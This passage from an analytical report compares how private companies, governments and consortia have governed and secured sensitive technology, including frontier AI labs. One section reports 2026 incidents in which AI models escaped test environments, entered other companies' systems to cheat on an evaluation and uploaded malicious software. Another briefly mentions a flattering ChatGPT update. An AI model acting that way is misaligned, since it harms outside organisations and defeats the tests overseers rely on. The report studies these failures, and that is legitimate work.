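Privatization probably did some harm. Under a 1993 agreement, USEC was buying reactor fuel that Russia made by diluting 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium. The purchases reduced the Russian stockpile, but they also competed with USEC's own plants. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had advised President Clinton, warned that a private owner would have a motive to buy less than national security required. In 1999 USEC considered giving up its role because the price was hurting its profits, but it stayed, and the fuel from all 500 tonnes had arrived by 2013.

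USEC went bankrupt mainly because the government had earlier chosen the wrong technology and the company lacked the money to correct the mistake. USEC inherited two plants from the 1950s that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which uses roughly fifty times as much electricity as centrifuges do. The Department of Energy had spent billions of dollars on centrifuges, then cancelled them in 1985 in favour of a laser process. USEC gave up on the laser in 1999 and returned to centrifuges, but it could not afford to build a commercial plant, and the government never granted the $2 billion loan guarantee USEC wanted. Demand for enrichment then fell after the Fukushima accident.

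Urenco had the better machine from the start, so USEC's failure is weak evidence both against private ownership and for consortia. Shared ownership may have helped Urenco keep that machine, since no single government could cancel the programme when its priorities changed. It also gave Urenco three home markets, which made plants easier to finance.

### Shared ownership and one member's security

Shared ownership did not cause most of the failures in the Khan case. A purely Dutch project could have hired him through the same subcontractor, let him take papers home and ignored the same photographer's warnings. The joint rules were better than the national practice, because requiring approval from all three governments might have kept him away from the secrets.

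But the partners could not ensure that the Dutch followed those rules. In June 1979 a British minister told Parliament that the three governments agreed on security rules and each applied them on its own territory (Hansard, 1979). Britain and West Germany had a veto over Khan's access, but they could use it only if somebody in the Netherlands told them about him. The Manhattan Project had made a similar mistake when it relied on Britain's vetting of Klaus Fuchs.

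Sharing also increased the damage one breach could do. Khan translated German designs in the Netherlands, so West Germany lost secrets through an office it did not supervise. Adding members makes a breach more likely too. If each of nine countries held a complete set of secrets and had an independent 1 per cent chance each year of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak in ten years would be about 60 per cent (1 − 0.99⁹⁰), compared with about 10 per cent for one country alone.

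Forethought's plan to split the keys among the founders would reduce this risk, because a thief would need pieces from six countries. But the plan mainly protects the weights in storage, since a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it. Half of the project's computing power would be spread over eight countries outside the United States, each with its own contractors. A reply in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that the project could require contractors to meet strict security standards. But Urenco's members had also agreed on strict rules, so an AI consortium would need its own inspectors too, with the right to enter a subcontractor's office in any member country and see its staff list.

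## Stolen secrets at the NSA, the CIA and Microsoft

Khan's colleagues saw his notepad, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Model weights are also files, so the closest evidence of how well different owners would guard them comes from thefts of other software and data. Three of the best-known thefts happened at the NSA, the CIA and Microsoft.

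### The NSA's tools and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. The agency has never publicly explained how it lost them. An NSA employee and a contractor went to prison for taking secret files home, but prosecutors charged neither with supplying the group.

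In April 2017 the group released a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. On 12 May, hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. The American and British governments later linked the hackers to North Korea. Within days WannaCry had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run England's public hospitals and other health services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

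The NSA's share of the blame is hard to measure. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many victims had not installed it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also points to North Korea's aims, the state of the health service's computers and the growth of Bitcoin. But the hospitals had no say in whether the NSA kept such a tool or how well the agency guarded it.

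### The CIA's weapons makers

On 7 March 2017 the website WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen them about a year earlier. The task force put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is so wide because the network where the tools were developed had too few records to show what the thief had taken.

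The unit that made the tools had prioritized building weapons over securing its own systems, and the task force called its daily security "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, and most of the sensitive weapons were not kept in separate compartments on the network. The unit did not monitor what users did, and it let them access old data indefinitely. It had also failed to prepare for a leak of its tools. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, the leak made the CIA shut down some intelligence operations and alerted adversaries to its techniques.

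Even so, the network was accredited and met every CIA requirement then in force, much as the 737 MAX had passed certification. The CIA had secured its main office network early, but it let the units that ran specialized systems decide how, or whether, to police their own security. No single officer had the power to make sure every system was secure, so nobody was accountable when one wasn't.

Senator Ron Wyden blamed the intelligence agencies' exemption from the cybersecurity directives that bind other departments, CPO Magazine reported. The exemption is probably part of the explanation, and it resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's power to judge its own weapons plants. But the task force also blamed spending choices and cultural resistance. After breaches at other agencies, the CIA knew which safeguards it needed but was slow to install them.

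The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, which was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy.

### How Microsoft lost officials' email

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and private experts.

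The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, secret codes the company uses to vouch for its users' identities. Microsoft had intended to retire this key in March 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped entirely after a large outage in 2021, and it did not prioritize an automatic replacement system. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other large cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked, though this finding relied heavily on those companies' own descriptions.

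The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written its own alert, using activity logs that came only with a more expensive Microsoft licence. The Commerce Department, which did not have that licence, learned of its losses from Microsoft a week after the State Department's discovery and could not fully determine what had been taken.

In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft of the key. It soon realized it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, and told the board in November. It corrected the public version only the following March, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft had called the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would underestimate their own risk. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not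 know how or when it had lost the key.

Microsoft had cancelled the stolen key and fixed the related flaw by early July 2023. It later stopped charging extra for the logs that had exposed the intrusion. In November 2023 it began a company-wide security programme, and in 2024 tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credits the company with significant effort, but he sat on the board and wrote within weeks of its report, too early to judge the results. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had read some of its executives' email. This time its own security staff had detected the intrusion, about seven weeks after it began.

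### Who noticed and who paid

| | NSA | CIA | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the owner found out | The tools appeared online | WikiLeaks announced it | A customer raised the alarm |
| Time before the owner knew | Not public | About a year | About a month for the email, unknown for the key |
| Who investigated | The agency and the FBI | An internal task force and the FBI | Microsoft, government agencies and the review board |
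| What the public learned | No official account | Redacted excerpts, in 2020 | A detailed report within a year |
| Who suffered the harm | Mostly strangers | The agency and its operations | Customers |

None of the three discovered its loss through its own monitoring. A government department caught the theft that Microsoft had missed, but the CIA had failed to install comparable monitoring on its own network.

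The Microsoft case has by far the best public record, because a government body investigated a private company and published what it found. The public has the CIA excerpts only because prosecutors used them as evidence in a trial. Sen. Ron Wyden then obtained them from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Public investigations of companies are also easily disrupted. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the review board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

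The CIA employee was sentenced to 40 years in prison in 2024, partly for unrelated crimes, after a first trial ended with a hung jury on the main charges. The task force thought it unfair to blame the unit's current managers, most of whom had arrived after the theft. In the Microsoft case, the review board had no power to fine anyone. The company's chief executive asked for a smaller cash bonus and received about half of what he could have had, but his total pay for the year still rose 63 per cent, to $79 million.

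### Why counting breaches misleads

The number of thefts that become public depends on how many people try, how often they succeed, and how often anyone hears about it. Suppose an agency faces 100 serious attempts a year, of which 2 per cent succeed and a quarter of the successes become public. Suppose a company faces 10, of which 10 per cent succeed and half of the successes become public. Each would average one publicly known theft every two years, although an attempt on the company is five times as likely to succeed. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable real ones.

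Intelligence agencies probably face stronger attackers than companies do, because rival states will spend more to steal the agencies' secrets. But this doesn't excuse the CIA's loss, since a single employee was able to take its secrets.

Secrecy biases the record in the agencies' favour. Both agencies' losses became known because somebody published the files, whereas a foreign spy would have kept quiet. The CIA task force admitted that if the files had been stolen for a foreign state and not published, the agency might still not know of the loss, and that the same was true of the vast majority of data on its specialized systems. Companies also have reasons to hide a theft, but their customers can discover it, as one of Microsoft's did. In RAND (2024), a study of how to protect model weights, many national security experts said that the public never hears about most attacks by the best-equipped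 states.

The stolen secrets also differ in how much of the damage an owner can undo. Microsoft could cancel its key, and software companies can repair the flaws that a leaked hacking tool exploits, but nobody can cancel a stolen copy of a model's weights. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, however, while WannaCry spread using its victims' own computers.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's study groups defences into five security levels according to which attackers they should be able to stop, rather than counting breaches.

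| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard security products, limits on sharing accounts |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Logs of all sensitive access, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Tightly restricted access to the weights, constant monitoring, two independent layers of defence |
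| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, protections built into hardware, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks, eight independent layers |

The CIA's unit would have failed level 1 for sharing passwords and level 2 for its missing logs, so state ownership doesn't guarantee even basic security.

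The levels come from expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security staff and employees of AI companies. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must allow only a few dozen people to access the weights.

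A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes them harder to steal. An owner can limit how fast data leaves the building and notice an unusually large transfer. Size may have helped to save the CIA's finished tools. But it offers no protection if nobody monitors transfers, and the CIA may have lost as much as 34 terabytes without noticing.

Research methods are also worth stealing, and RAND has since extended the levels to cover them. They are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, messages and people's heads. American agencies have also warned that Chinese companies are training models on the outputs of American ones, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

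### Where the AI companies stand

Outsiders mostly have to estimate the companies' security levels. In 2024, Belfield reported that none had reached level 3. Later, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* guessed that OpenAI was slightly above level 2. It also criticized Anthropic for excluding many insiders from its security standard just before the company had to meet it. In 2026, Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly level 3.

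In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic admitted in August that it could not withstand sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The estimates are rough, but they agree with one another and with Anthropic's admission.

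The companies could close much of the remaining gap themselves. Rosen's remedies include isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can access, which could slow research. The CIA's unit and Microsoft faced the same choice between output and security, and got it wrong. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the government should require the companies to do much more.

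RAND found in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. A group that includes security staff from the AI companies has since drafted requirements meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It leaves open whether a company can vet its staff well enough without the government.

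Gekker and colleagues likewise hold that no company can handle state attackers alone. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter such attacks as the most important priority and joint investment by government and companies as the sixth. Three of the authors work for a firm that sells security services to AI companies and governments. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, go further and argue that the federal government must treat the laboratories' security as its own responsibility.

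A government can supply secret intelligence about attackers and run background checks that a private employer cannot match, and it could do both without owning the laboratory. Neither would have been enough at the CIA, where the thief was an employee with authorized access, so an AI company that used the government's vetting would still need to monitor the people who passed it.

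## The frontier AI companies from 2023 to 2026

Most of the institutions compared so far have decades of records. The frontier AI companies have only about four years of records, but these are direct evidence about private AI development rather than an analogy. The best evidence concerns accountability. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave an unusual body power over the business, and OpenAI's has already tried to use that power.

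### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It later set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to make it profitable. In theory, the directors could dismiss the chief executive or stop a project regardless of the cost to investors.

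On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but giving no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

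An outside review found that the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. Although the board wasn't trying to stop a dangerous model, the episode is the best test so far of whether it could have. The board had complete legal power, but kept it for less than a week because the staff could take their knowledge elsewhere. Nine in ten employees were ready to follow Altman, which made him close to the irreplaceable manager in the model by Hart and colleagues, so control of the company gave the board very little.

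A board that could show staff an alarming test result might have kept more of them on its side, but it would first have needed to know about the result. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Nationalization would not remove this problem. A government could own the weights outright and still find that the people who understood them had resigned.

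### Conditions from two attorneys general

Altman's dismissal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company at first wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

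OpenAI kept its nonprofit in charge after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. In October 2025 its for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake that Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued at $130 billion.

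The attorneys general dropped their objections in exchange for promises listed in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. Senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The foundation must give the office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission.

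Notice is weaker than a veto, although Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court. The foundation's control rests on a special class of share, and the foundation decides for itself whether to give that up. Bracy, who campaigned for California to step in, points out that the foundation could sell its whole 26 per cent stake and still choose the board (*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026). She thinks this raises questions for the securities regulator. Selling the stake might also make the foundation more willing to stop a profitable product, since it would no longer lose money by doing so.

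The foundation's directors would have to stop the company if necessary, but nine of the 11 currently sit on the company's board too, according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second independent member.

Robert Weissman, a campaigner quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calls the foundation's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did overrule the business once, in 2023, but the outcome is better evidence for his conclusion than the reason he gives. The new committee's powers are clearer than the old board's, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it uses them. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker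 that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

A stock market listing would have forced OpenAI to disclose more. The company had filed confidentially for one by June 2026, but in September Altman put it on hold, saying that safety should come first (Revell 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). The delay spares the company some pressure from investors, but it also postpones a prospectus like the one Anthropic published in October.

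### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation. Lichtenberg (2026) describes its five classes of shares in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The public buys class A shares, which have one vote each but together never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the vote. A single class F share carries the other 50.1 per cent on almost all shareholder decisions. It belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. If most of them can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the class A votes. The share ceases to exist once the company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

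Anthropic's seven founders each hold about 240 million class A shares. The company has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the total, into a charitable fund. That ratio implies that the founders together own about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would leave them with around 2 per cent of the company but still a majority of the vote. Bostrom's plan for a company owned by the whole world allowed control to be more concentrated than profits, and at Anthropic it is much more concentrated.

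The founders' majority does not let them elect most of the board, because one class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors. The trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in Anthropic, and four are filled. The current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Trustees choose their own successors, though the founders helped pick the first trustees.

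The trust can't simply order a project to stop, because the filing denies it any authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. A worried trustee would have to persuade the others to replace directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the executives. The trust may also have quicker powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article from just before the filing, reported that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer who studied the company's charter, found that the trust had to receive advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

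The same study found a more mundane weakness. One of the four directors appointed by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left the trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats, although the trust is meant to choose most of the board. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, which had two members when Anthropic filed, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* But the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, and those rules allow Anthropic to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a founder and the chief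 executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on an ordinary release? | The chief executive or a designated alternative, on advice from an internal safety group | Management, with no clear rule that sends the decision to the board |
| Who could overrule them? | The foundation's safety and security committee | The board |
| Who chooses the board? | The foundation | The trust (four seats) and, in practice, the founders (three) |
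| Main weakness | Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board | The trust acts mainly through the directors it picks |

OpenAI's overseers have the clearer power to halt a release, while Anthropic's are more separate from the business. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studied Anthropic's prospectus, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to refer a dangerous release to the board. Neither company's arrangement gives a vote to the people a dangerous model might harm, and neither has yet been tested by a chief executive who wanted to go ahead with such a model and had the staff's support.

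### Voluntary safety frameworks

Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks. In them, a company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will put in place before going further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks.

The frontier AI companies have kept some of their promises when it was inconvenient. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give meaningful help to someone making a weapon, so it released the model under the stricter protections that its policy reserved for that case. But Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard just before the launch, as AI Lab Watch complained.

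Other promises weakened as competition grew. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to give research on controlling systems smarter than people a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible for this research, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report, which it published weeks later.

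Anthropic made the largest retreat. Its 2023 policy committed it to stopping the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, Time reported, the company replaced this with a version that no longer required it to stop unilaterally, arguing that stopping would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as taking a similar position, in which Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but adopt the rest of its plan for pacing frontier development only if the whole industry did.

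Anthropic may be right that a company that stopped alone would only lose its influence. But outsiders had treated the promise as evidence that the company would act against its own interest, and Anthropic kept it only until doing so looked likely to hurt the company. Private development could realistically fail this way, because every company can honestly give the same reason. A state project with a foreign rival would have some of the same problem.

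The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, asks outside experts to grade the companies. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over much more capable systems. The institute is an advocate, but it applied the same questions to every company, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades themselves.

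### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, four companies admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. The first was OpenAI, which said its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation (Fortune, 21 July).

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, which it analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In one case a model uploaded malicious software to a public repository that programmers use. Anthropic did not put all the blame on the set-up. It judged that the models had misbehaved, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings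 were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. (Government testers in Britain reported a separate incident with a Claude model.)

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

These were plainly failures of safety. The companies were testing whether their models could break into computers, so they had strong reason to check that the computers were their own. Four competitors made similar mistakes at about the same time, as Komesar's remark about institutions that fail together would suggest. A state laboratory with the same engineers and methods might well have made one too.

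The disclosures compare well with the Green Run, which the US government hid from Hanford's neighbours for almost four decades. But the companies that had been broken into might have revealed the breaches themselves, and once OpenAI had made its disclosure, its rivals had good reason to search their own records. Nobody knows how long the AI companies would have waited without these pressures.

### Stolen files and leaked weights

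The best-documented theft from an AI developer took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train its models. According to the original indictment, he took more than 500 files over about a year and avoided Google's monitoring by first copying their contents into a notes program. Meanwhile, he was working with one Chinese technology company and founding another. Prosecutors also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China.

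Google discovered the copying in December 2023, about a year and a half after it started. Ding was arrested in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In one way this is a better result than the Dutch got with Abdul Qadeer Khan, who never went to prison for his theft. But Google's own defences failed for just as long against an employee with authorised access, and it took the FBI and federal prosecutors to punish him.

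OpenAI was slower to tell the public about a smaller breach. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed their technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government and had taken no customer data. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

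Model weights have also leaked. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public message board. Meta could not get them back. The damage was limited because the model was not dangerous, and Meta published the weights of its successor a few months later. A leak of a 2026 frontier model would be more serious, and the companies' defences were still at or below the third of RAND's five security levels.

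### Lawsuits and state laws

By June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were investigating how OpenAI treats its users, their data and children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Florida sued the company that month, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for younger users, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

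Lawsuits have probably already changed OpenAI's product. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, and it introduced parental controls the next month. OpenAI may have been planning the controls anyway, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped them up. Such lawsuits depend on an identifiable victim and a harm that has already happened, so they do much less to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

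California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to act earlier. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

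New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

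The fines are tiny compared with revenue. At its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The duties to publish matter more, because they make it an offence for a large developer to ignore its own framework, but each company still writes that framework itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training. SB 53 allows such a change if the company publishes it and gives a reason.

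California's definition of an incident is also narrow. A theft of weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic's four break-ins would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the models did not deceive the company. The public learned of them because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

Revenue is a sensible measure of which companies to regulate because rules based on the computing power behind each model go out of date quickly. Many such rules would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained their abilities from extra training at the end. For this reason, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes regulating companies rather than individual models. However, a revenue threshold would miss a laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and nothing yet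 to sell.

Ball would also let developers choose oversight by government-approved private certifiers in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Certifiers could inspect a company before anyone was harmed, which courts can't do. But limiting lawsuits would weaken one of the few outside pressures that seem to have worked, and Boeing's record shows how hard it is to check a company while depending on it for income. The same difficulty will arise with the Illinois audits if the developers pick and pay their auditors.

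### Quick corrections and the cost of candour

The companies can fairly claim to correct visible mistakes faster than almost any institution discussed so far. Rocky Flats, for example, took 11 years to admit that its waste drums were leaking. When OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas, it began withdrawing the update three days later. It then published an explanation admitting that some of its testers had felt something was slightly off and that it had gone ahead because other measures looked good.

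The correction was fast partly because a company can replace a model on its own servers in hours, and partly because users noticed the model's flattery at once and could have switched to a competitor. But nobody outside OpenAI could see the breach of its internal forum, which took more than a year to become public.

Rivalry has also produced some useful scrutiny, which improves the information that reaches the public. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results, including unflattering ones. Two divisions of one national laboratory might do this just as well, but they would have less to gain from finding fault with each other. However, the same rivalry makes restraint harder, and it gave both companies their reason for loosening their frameworks.

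Counting failures, like counting stolen secrets, makes the companies that disclose the most look worst. Anthropic reported four break-ins, which may mean that its models are more reckless than others or that the company looked harder for such incidents. Safety ratings instead favor companies that disclose more. Graders give credit for published policies, so a company can score well without being safe in practice.

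## The US government's dealings with AI companies in 2026

The US government would be the most likely owner of a nationalized AI project and the most likely leader of a consortium. It already has considerable power over AI companies because it buys from them, regulates exports and controls access to military secrets. How it used that power in 2026 is direct evidence of how it would use the greater power it would have in either role.

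### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the government's dispute with Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing those terms and couldn't see what the military was asking Claude to do.

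In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth answered that no supplier should hold a veto over military operations.

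The Pentagon's position has merit because voters can remove a government but not Amodei, and because a contractor that chooses which lawful military operations to support is making public policy. Anthropic's position also has merit, because "all lawful uses" is a weak limit if the law is out of date, and because Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how its model fails.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

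Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He made the formal determination on 3 March. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had written the justification for it. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

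Michael gave his justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after both public announcements. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

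An army needs to know that its suppliers will not abandon it during a war, but the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once the military had installed it. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon could have accepted and ended the contract, which nobody disputes it had the right to do.

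### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252, from a 2010 law | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
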